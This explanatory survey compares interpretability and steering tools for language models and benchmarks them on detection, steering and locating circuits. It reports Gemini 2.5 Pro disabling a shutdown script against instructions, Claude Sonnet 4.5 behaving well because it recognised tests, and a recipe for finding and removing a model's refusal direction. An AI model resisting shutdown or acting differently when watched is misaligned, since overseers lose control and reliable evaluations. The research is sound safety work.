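# How general are interpretability and steering tools? Reuse across models, tasks and questions

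## The tools, and what it means for one to be general

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. Developers design the training process, but that process sets the model's billions of parameters, or weights, and even the developers mostly do not understand how they work. Interpretability tools examine the model's internal workings, and steering tools change them while the model runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several practical aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

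Most of these tools are first built for one model and one problem. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers build a tool for one model, usually from labelled examples, and rebuild it from scratch for the next. How much of that rebuilding is necessary depends partly on what we mean by "the tool" and by "general".

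### Inside a language model

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. Neither block overwrites the list. Each computes something and adds it on, so that, in the account of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the list x after one layer becomes

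x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)).

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine which token the model is likely to write next.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and an arrow in that space is a direction. Much of the field rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation lies along that concept's direction. Researchers are interested in directions because a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by packing them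 along nearly perpendicular directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

### Five tools that look inside, and some that do not

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activation whether some concept is present. Researchers train it on labelled examples without changing the model. An accurate probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activation, but Zhang and colleagues stress that this is weaker than showing that the model uses the information.

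A steering vector is a direction v that someone adds to a model's activations while it runs, replacing an activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change, so steering takes little compute and is easy to undo. Steering can have side effects if the direction is entangled with other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list, with only a few entries active at once, and then rebuilds the original from that list. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, so a model with 4,096 numbers per activation would need about 65,000 to over 500,000 entries. Ideally each entry, or feature, stands for one thing a person could name. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which takes a lot of compute on large models. If the rebuilt activation differs from the original, the features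 describe a slightly different model from the real one.

The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and returns a ranked list of tokens. It needs no training or labels, but it depends on the middle layers storing concepts along the same directions as the last layer, which they may not do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, cite earlier work in which the lens failed entirely on two model families, BLOOM and OPT.

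Activation readers are language models trained to put activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents readers that take activations and any written question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and answer in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which has two halves. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short description without taking a question, and the other half turns the description back into an activation.

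All five are white-box tools, meaning they need access to a model's internals. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, includes several black-box tools. One is prefilling, where the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Another prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

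Whether a tool can be reused on another model depends partly on the access it needs. A prefilled opening is just text, so an investigator can try it on any model that accepts one. White-box tools require the weights, or at least the activations, which only the developer has for many commercial models. One of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles does work on a closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but several team members work at Anthropic, which made it.

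### How to compute a refusal direction

Chat models refuse requests they classify as harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a short procedure to look for an internal representation of refusal.

1. Run the model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At every layer, record the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer.
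2. For each layer and token position, average the harmful activations, average the harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a mean difference. Whatever is peculiar to one request tends to wash out in the averaging, and what separates the two groups remains.
3. Test each of these candidate vectors on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Keep the one that best brings on refusal when added and best prevents it when removed, while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

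The direction is r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), where μ is the average activation. Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The three steps above are a method, and the method worked on all 13 models. Each run produced a separate vector fitted to one model, so saying that the refusal direction "works on 13 models" describes the method, not a single vector. Each vector is a fitted tool. If someone built a program with a slider that made a chat model more or less ready to refuse, the slider would be an interface, which is what the user types or moves and what the user sees. People call all three "the tool", but they differ greatly in how far they can be reused.

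### What travels

The method transfers well across models. Armstrong and colleagues computed mean differences from the same numbers of prompts on 11 chat models from five families. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction with 450 prompts of each kind, at three depths in the model.

The settings a recipe needs still vary from model to model. Armstrong and colleagues took the activation halfway up the stack of layers in ten of their 11 models, but in Qwen2.5-72B the direction worked only at three quarters of the way up. The strength needed varied more. They looked for the lowest strength at which a model's own direction made it refuse half of a set of harmless prompts, expressed as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations. This was a tenth for Gemma-2-27B and eight tenths for Llama-3.1-8B. The recipe also ran on Mistral-7B but produced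 a weak vector. That model refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, and adding the direction brought refusals of harmless prompts to just 20%.

The fitted tool can hardly be reused on another model without changes. The most obvious obstacle is size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 4,096 numbers in each activation and 32 layers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists 3,584 numbers and 42 layers for the 9-billion-parameter model. A refusal vector from Llama is therefore 512 numbers too long to add to a Gemma activation. Layer numbers don't match up either, since layer 16 is halfway through Llama but less than two fifths of the way through Gemma.

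Equal size would not be enough. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Mistral 7B as also having 4,096 numbers per layer, so a computer could add Llama's vector to Mistral's activations without an error. But the residual stream has no built-in basis, as Petrowitsch and colleagues put it, meaning that it has no fixed set of axes. If we rotated the whole activation space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would give the same outputs, details of rescaling aside, but every activation inside it would be different. Nothing in the task of predicting text favours one orientation over another, so nothing would make two separately trained models end up with the same one.

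Suppose, as a toy example, that activations had only two numbers. In model A the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), so the recipe gives (4, 0). Model B behaves identically but represents refusal with the second number and the formality of the text with the first, so the recipe gives (0, 4). Each vector is correct for its own model, but adding A's vector to B's activations makes B more formal without changing how often it refuses.

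Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* complicates the theory a little by showing that some coordinates do stand out from the rest in practice. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. So the axes inside a model are not wholly arbitrary, but the axes of two models may still not line up. To move a fitted vector between unrelated models, researchers first have to fit a map from one space to the other.

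A fitted tool is specific to one model, but it can also work, with some loss, on fine-tuned copies of that model. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, doesn't change a model's size, and light fine-tuning seems to leave most of its internal layout in place. Karvonen and colleagues apply their oracles to fine-tuned copies of the original model with no extra training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA also still works after light fine-tuning of its model, with reconstruction getting noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. This matters to auditors, who often receive a modified copy. Training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit itself, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

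An interface can stay the same when the model and the tool behind it change. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of four models, but a user can ask all four the same question in the same words. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90, on newer chips, for Llama-3.3-70B. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and groups NLAs, activation oracles and the logit lens as "readers", because each turns an activation into text that any monitor that accepts text can use.

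| Tool | Method | What someone must fit for each model | What the user supplies and gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a classifier on labelled activations | The classifier | A text; a score for one concept |
| Steering vector | Subtract one average activation from another | The vector, its layer and its strength | A prompt and a strength; a changed answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Train a network to rebuild activations from a few features | A dictionary of features for each layer studied | A text; a list of active features |
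| Logit lens | Apply the output matrix to an earlier layer | Nothing | A text; a ranked list of tokens |
| Activation oracle | Train a language model to answer questions about activations | The oracle | A text and a question; an answer in words |

The logit lens needs no fitting because it uses each model's own output matrix, but it failed on BLOOM and OPT. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the assumption behind the logit lens with a measurement of how a small change at a given layer alters the final one. It has to be fitted once for each model, with one matrix per layer. Each sample passage used in the fitting takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for every number in an activation.

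### Four ways to be general

Most people take generality to mean generality across models, which itself has several senses. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which two models could have the "same" mechanism: it could match in function, position, when it appears during training, its relations to other parts, or where it sits in the space of weights or activations. Refusal directions match in function across many models and roughly in relative depth, but their coordinates do not match at all.

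Trott's own experiment tracked attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, in small open models from the Pythia family. It covered four model sizes, with nine versions of each that differed in their random seed. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appeared at about the same point in training in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens, but their location in the network was much less consistent. A tool that identified a particular head by its location could therefore miss it in another model with the same design and training data.

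The mean-difference recipe is also highly general across concepts and tasks. Armstrong and colleagues applied it to 50 positive and 50 negative reviews to get a sentiment probe, and a close variant, run on correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, gave a direction for correctness. The fitted refusal vector lacks this generality because it concerns only refusal. By contrast, a single fitted SAE dictionary covers a great many concepts in its one model. However, the user is limited to the features found in training, and Zhang and colleagues note that broad, common features can crowd out narrower ones.

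A tool may also fail to generalise across inputs and settings, even when the model and the concept stay the same. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* computes its directions from single-turn requests under a one-line system prompt. Success on these short requests is weak evidence that the directions would work in long conversations, in other languages or for an agent working through a series of steps. Armstrong and colleagues cite work in which refusal in broader contexts needed several directions. Probes have the same weakness, since their results depend on which examples are chosen and which token is read.

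The last respect is the kind of question a tool can answer. An investigator may want to know whether a concept is present, what happens if it changes, which part of the network produces it, or just what the network is doing. The refusal vector can answer the first two, since one can measure how far an activation lies along it, or add it and watch the output. It does not reveal which attention heads produce the refusal, or what else the model is representing at that moment. Finding the vector also requires someone to suspect that refusal is worth looking for and to collect two sets of examples. Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into concept-based work, which starts from an idea and looks for the part of the network that matches it, and reverse engineering, which starts from the parts and tries to work out what each is for. Probes and mean differences belong to the first group and SAEs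 to the second. A user can ask an activation oracle about a chosen concept or about a part of the network, but only a comparison can show whether it answers as well as a tool built for that one question.

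## Why a tool's usefulness depends on the question

Comparing an activation oracle with a probe requires a definition of good performance, which is hard to give in the abstract.

1. People use interpretability tools to get explanations, and an explanation is an answer to a question.
2. Questions differ in what counts as a good answer.
3. So we can measure a tool's worth only against a question, or a stated list of questions.

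Philosophers of science worked out the first step decades ago, and machine learning researchers took up the second in 2017, before most of today's tools existed.

### Explanations as answers

Much of twentieth-century philosophy of science looked for a relation between a theory and a fact that would make one explain the other, no matter who was asking. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that the relation has a third member, the context in which someone asks. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents it, a why-question has three parts. The topic P is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class X is the set of alternatives that might have held instead. The relevance relation R is the kind of reason the person wants. An answer then has the form

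P, rather than anything else in X, because A,

where A is true and bears the relation R to P and X.

Van Fraassen's example is the question "Why is this conductor warped?" The person asking may want to know why this conductor is warped but the one beside it isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They may want to know what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others.

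The same happens with language models. Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, and its developer asks why. Three answers could be true at once, depending on what the developer compares the refusal with. If the question is why the model refused instead of answering, the reason may be that its activations lay far along its refusal direction, which the developer can check by subtracting that direction. If the question is why it refused this request when it would have answered one about how to "close" the program, the reason is the word "kill", and the developer can find that out by rewording the request, without looking inside the model. If the question is why it refused when last month's version answered the same request, the developer needs to compare the two versions or look at what was new in the training data.

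Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on R, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. The usual reply is that accepted science rules such relations out, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves the theory with little to add. Similarly, if any question will do, we can make any tool look useful by picking a question it happens to answer. Step 3 is therefore of little value unless someone has a reason to care about the question other than the tool's success on it.

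The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates two claims. The first, which nearly everyone accepts, is that our interests determine which question we ask. The second is that our interests also determine whether an answer explains the fact, even once the question is fully specified. Van Fraassen seems to hold both, but the argument about tools depends only on the first. Our interests determine whether we look for lies, but whether a probe detects them in a particular set of conversations is a matter of fact.

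### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers were judging interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They had earlier systems in mind, such as decision trees that help doctors with a diagnosis, but their main recommendation, that the evaluation should match the claim, still applies. Someone who says that a tool helps doctors should test it on doctors making diagnoses. A simplified experiment with ordinary volunteers is enough to test the more general claim that people find a certain type of explanation easy to follow. Researchers can also skip human subjects and optimise a formal stand-in, such as how few elements an explanation contains, but mainly when earlier experiments have validated it.

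Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested why needs might differ. A doctor with little time may want the reason for one decision, while a scientist exploring a large data set may have days and want general patterns. To find out which differences matter, they proposed a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Statistical techniques like those used to recommend films could then group similar tasks and suggest a method for a new one.

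That definition limits interpretability to explaining things to people. Steering by itself doesn't explain anything, so for steering tools we have to use "question" more loosely, to include "can I make the model stop doing this?"

### Five kinds of question

People bring at least five kinds of question to a language model, and the test of success is different for each.

1. *Is a concept present?* An auditor might ask whether a model represents its own statement as false. The test is accuracy on labelled examples that the tool has not seen, preferably including some that look quite unlike the ones used to build it. AxBench, a benchmark for such tools, scores detection separately from steering.

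2. *Can the behaviour be changed?* The test is to count how often the behaviour occurs with and without the intervention, and to check that the model's other abilities have survived. A tool can pass even if nobody understands why it works.

3. *Where is the computation?* The answer is usually a circuit, meaning a set of parts, such as particular attention heads, that produce the behaviour together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the standard as showing that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient. If it is necessary, disabling it removes the behaviour. If it is sufficient, the behaviour survives when everything else is disabled. Networks make the first half awkward to test, because when one part stops working another will sometimes take over its job.

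4. *What unknown thing is going on?* Nobody can label examples in advance here, since nobody knows what to label. Researchers can plant a secret in a model and see whether investigators who don't know it manage to find it. In an ordinary model they have to turn a suspected discovery into a prediction and check that. False leads matter too, because somebody has to follow them up.

5. *What would the model do if the input were different?* The test is to predict the output before running the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change would have led to a different one. Either version needs a comparison group without the explanation, since people can often guess what a model will do anyway.

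Passing one test is weak evidence that a tool will pass the others. A probe may detect a concept that the model never uses, and steering along the probe's direction may then have no useful effect. A circuit may be faithful on the inputs researchers used to find it but a poor guide to what the model does on others.

### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had aimed to reverse engineer neural networks almost completely announced that it had reorganised its work around specific problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then find a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks that goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team then recommends minimalism,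 which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only when those have failed.

Its main example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at spotting the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the Google DeepMind team, says the researchers made the vector by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt about a conversation with a real user from its activations on a prompt about being tested.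 Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, although the field had spent far more effort on them.

This is strong evidence that the vector changed the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what Sonnet would do when nobody is testing it, which is a question of the fifth kind. The vector might also carry a concept related to misbehaviour, in which case adding or subtracting it would produce misbehaviour the model would never have shown on its own. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but lists it as something to check.

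The team's experience with SAEs was another reason for the change. For much of 2024 it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a somewhat lower error mattered. Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned seven years earlier against this mistake of optimising a formal proxy before anyone had shown that it was valid. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did badly at unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model. They were good at revealing things nobody had expected, for instance that models represent whether they know any facts about the person or thing under discussion.

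Nanda says that SAEs do worse than linear probes and steering vectors if you know which concept you want to detect or change, but are "actually pretty great" if you don't know what is happening in the system. A research group that had tested SAEs on only one of these kinds of question would have misjudged how useful they are for the other.

Google DeepMind also gives more general reasons. Models now show behaviour worth studying, such as reward hacking and hints of scheming, and researchers have better ways to create such behaviour in models so that they can practise studying it. Reverse engineering has disappointed the team. SAEs still reconstruct activations with large errors, and most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and agents. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It wants reverse engineering to continue as one approach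 among several, and would judge it by results on tasks too.

In one case from the team's own research, simple methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time. They could test how the model would behave with a different input without examining its internals.

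### Does chasing a metric crowd out understanding?

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pivot, raises Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. The harder researchers work on a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal behind it. Google DeepMind agrees, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for flaws in the proxy, test it on different data, and replace it when it stops tracking the goal. This should help, but someone still has to judge whether the proxy tracks the goal, and the team wanted a proxy because researchers' judgement of their own progress is unreliable.

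There is also a selection problem if work on a model's internals is judged by the same metric as prompting. Because that work takes more resources, researchers will continue only the projects that beat prompting, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. A project that didn't improve the metric would look like a failure, even if researchers learned a lot from it.

Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Another is to derive a prediction from a hypothesis and test it. For example, the hypothesis that a single direction controls refusal led to the prediction that removing the direction would stop a model refusing. The reply is convincing for understanding that yields a testable prediction fairly soon, but less convincing for a theory that needs years of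 work before it predicts anything. The team advises checking exploratory projects after about two weeks. It concedes that limits like this may cause the field to miss some important discoveries, but thinks that many researchers persist too long.

### Questions nobody has asked yet

A second objection is that a list of today's questions leaves out questions that will arise later. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks by comparing it to debugging a program. Print statements give a programmer a little information about things they already thought to check, while a debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, also expects future AI to look very different from current models. People who know why a method works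 have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

Gao points to real progress since 2022, when researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to account for one simple behaviour. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. However, it trained new models to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't yet show how to understand a model that somebody else has built. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise. For Gao this means that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means that full understanding is a long way off.

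A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding of a model is possible. If this means being able to answer arbitrary questions about the model, a person would have to take in far more detail than anyone can. Taking one question at a time doesn't solve this, because being certain of even one answer would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it false. One could settle for well-supported answers, but the commenter then sees little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one.

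History gives the ambitious side some support. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares doing AI without theory to doing structural engineering without models of wind shear, and notes that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. Such examples are selective, because they leave out the neglected fields that never became vital. Potts also acknowledges that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. The Sonnet 4.5 result came after Potts's paper and is closer to the success story Potts was missing, although it came from a steering vector and not from a deep theory.

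None of this contradicts step 3. Gao claims that understanding would work well for a long list of questions, many of which we can't write down yet. Google DeepMind's team gives more weight to the questions it can already test. They disagree about which questions to include and how much each should count, but both need a list of questions to judge how useful a tool is.

### Could one tool still be best?

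One tool may still be best for every question, even if how well it does varies with the question. Step 3 shows only that u(t, q), how well tool t does on question q, depends on q as well as on t. There may be a tool t* with u(t*, q) ≥ u(t, q) for every question q and every other tool t, so it doesn't follow that every question needs its own tool.

Suppose tool A scores 90 at detecting known concepts and 60 at finding unexpected ones, while tool B scores 80 and 40. Both tools' scores depend on the question, but A is better for both questions. If B's second score were 75, each tool would be better for one question. We can only find out which case applies by measuring. Nanda's account of SAEs fits the second case, since SAEs are better for discovery but probes and steering vectors are better when the concept is known. That account covers only a few tools, mostly as they stood in 2024 and 2025,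 and doesn't rule out a new tool that outperforms them all.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Google DeepMind and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant on a task that should be impossible without knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations, and then fine-tuning the assistant to answer people's questions. In the version its author helped to build, one network reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a second network answers using only that list. More data and computing power should make such an assistant better at many questions at once. Barez and colleagues write that no single approach to interpretability research is universally preferable, but they compare whole research programmes by their goals and resources, so their conclusion doesn't settle how well a tool like this would perform.

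A tool can also be the right choice without being the best on any single question. For example, three specialised tools might each score 90 on their own question and 10 on the other two, while a general tool scores 75 on all three. An auditor with one known question would do better with the specialised tool for it. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for, or who would have to rebuild all three specialised tools for every new model, may do better with the general one. If "tool" can also mean an interface to several fitted tools, a program that sends each question to the right specialist could score 90 on all three, even though none of the fitted tools is general.

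Settling the matter would require roughly the matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for, with results for the same tools on the same questions. They expected it to be expensive because each cell needs a test in a real application. For language models, the tests may also need repeating, since a score for one model may not hold for the next.

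## Which tools win at detecting, changing and locating

Two benchmarks from 2025 fill in part of the matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for. AxBench scores the same tools at detecting a concept and at steering with it. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores methods for locating a computation inside the network. Both benchmarks include Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. No tool came first at all three jobs, and the linear probe was nearly the best at detection but the worst at steering.

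### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers of each. It took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features and used a language model to write 144 training texts for each, some containing the concept and some not. All the methods that need labelled examples learned from these texts.

The detection score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on new texts. This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen text with the concept higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

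For steering, each tool had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores zero.

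The scores below are from *AxBench* and are averaged over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both jobs.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
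| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the probe are practically tied at detection, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. ReFT-r1 does fairly well at both, which suggests that one vector can detect and steer if it is trained to do both.

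The two SAE rows help explain why SAEs did badly. Features were first chosen by their existing labels, which a program wrote and which may be wrong. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated the labelled texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Poor labels therefore account for most of the SAEs' deficit at detection and, on this evidence, for none of their deficit at steering.

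Prompting had an advantage in this comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "include baseball in your answer" is an instruction. The ranking might not hold for traits that are hard to request, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) has since presented a steering method designed to mimic the effect of a prompt. The method beat prompting at one layer of each Gemma model, scoring 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant.

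### What SAEs gain from supervision

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, but with sparser SAEs, in which only about ten features are active at a time, and a different method of choosing and naming features.

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. A post about baseball, for example, might carry the tags "baseball" and "mlb". They ran posts from 11 forums through the model and recorded, for every SAE feature, the share of each post's tokens on which it was active. If a feature was active on a large share of the posts with some tag and on few others, that tag became its candidate label. They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that scored low on an existing measure of influence over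 the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. A random sample of 100 features from the denser SAEs, with their old labels, scored about as badly as in AxBench. Sparsity seemed to make little difference to steering, so most of the improvement probably came from the new selection and labels. More surprisingly, the result hardly changed when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the measure of influence and selected features only by how well they matched the tags.

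Two steered answers illustrate these scores. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. With a "China" feature turned up, it responded to a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by giving a guide to Beijing, which got full marks for the concept but zero overall. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for production use.

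The supervision takes more data and computation than a mean difference, which needs only two small sets of texts. It requires a large collection of posts that people have already tagged, with at least 50 examples of every usable tag, and a separate search for the right strength for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths with 20 answers each, so they generated 400 answers per feature before the judge rated any. Most forums took up to 24 hours on a machine with an H100, a high-end AI chip. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the selection rules by hand on seven of the forums at one layer, though the method carried over to the other four forums and to a second layer.

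The comparison is less favourable to SAEs than it first looks, for two reasons. First, the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from the new tags. Prompting scored higher on the new tags, probably because they are simpler, and LoRA might have too, but nobody ran it on them. Second, the selection starts from a dictionary of about 131,000 features and keeps the 50 pairs per forum that match best, whereas a user normally starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. The reply shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a given concept will have a good one. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using another group's SAEs, and didn't manage to steer it well.

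### Locating circuits and variables

Researchers often look for a circuit by using a probe to pick out the units that respond most strongly. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) shows that this method can miss other units that matter. In Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model, a probe for the start of the text picked out a small set of heads, and disabling them had a large effect on the model's predictions. But disabling a second set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had an effect at least as large.

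*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests locating directly on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. It has separate contests for finding the circuit for a whole task and for finding where the model stores a particular intermediate result.

Both contests rely on a technique called activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and a second version in which the right answer is different. The researchers run both and copy some activations from the second run into the first. If a proposed circuit is sufficient, replacing everything outside it should hardly affect the answer. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer, C the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the network with every component replaced. The faithfulness of the circuit is

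f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

An f of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and an f of 1 means it matches the full network. A circuit that includes nearly everything will be faithful, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. A circuit that leaves out some parts that work against the right answer might reach f = 1.5. The extra 0.5 improves its CPR but worsens its CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

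EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. It estimates the importance of all the connections from gradients instead of testing them one at a time. The gradients measure how the output responds to small changes, and they are taken at several points between the two inputs. For the sentence-completion task on Llama, its CMD rounded to 0.00, against 0.74 for circuits chosen at random. On a set of harder science questions, its CMD was worse, at 0.22.

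Testing every connection exactly sometimes gave much worse results than estimating each connection's effect. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the exact test had a CMD of 0.49 for sentence completion, against 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the exact test is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and because testing connections separately misses the effect of removing several at once.

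The second contest starts with a guess about how the model solves a task. In a multiple-choice question, the model might first work out the position of the right answer, say third, and then look up the letter printed there. To test this, the researchers run the model on one question whose right answer is third and another whose right answer is first. They then copy only the part of the activation thought to hold the position from the second run into the first. If that part does hold the position, the model should now answer the first question with the letter of its first choice. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected output.

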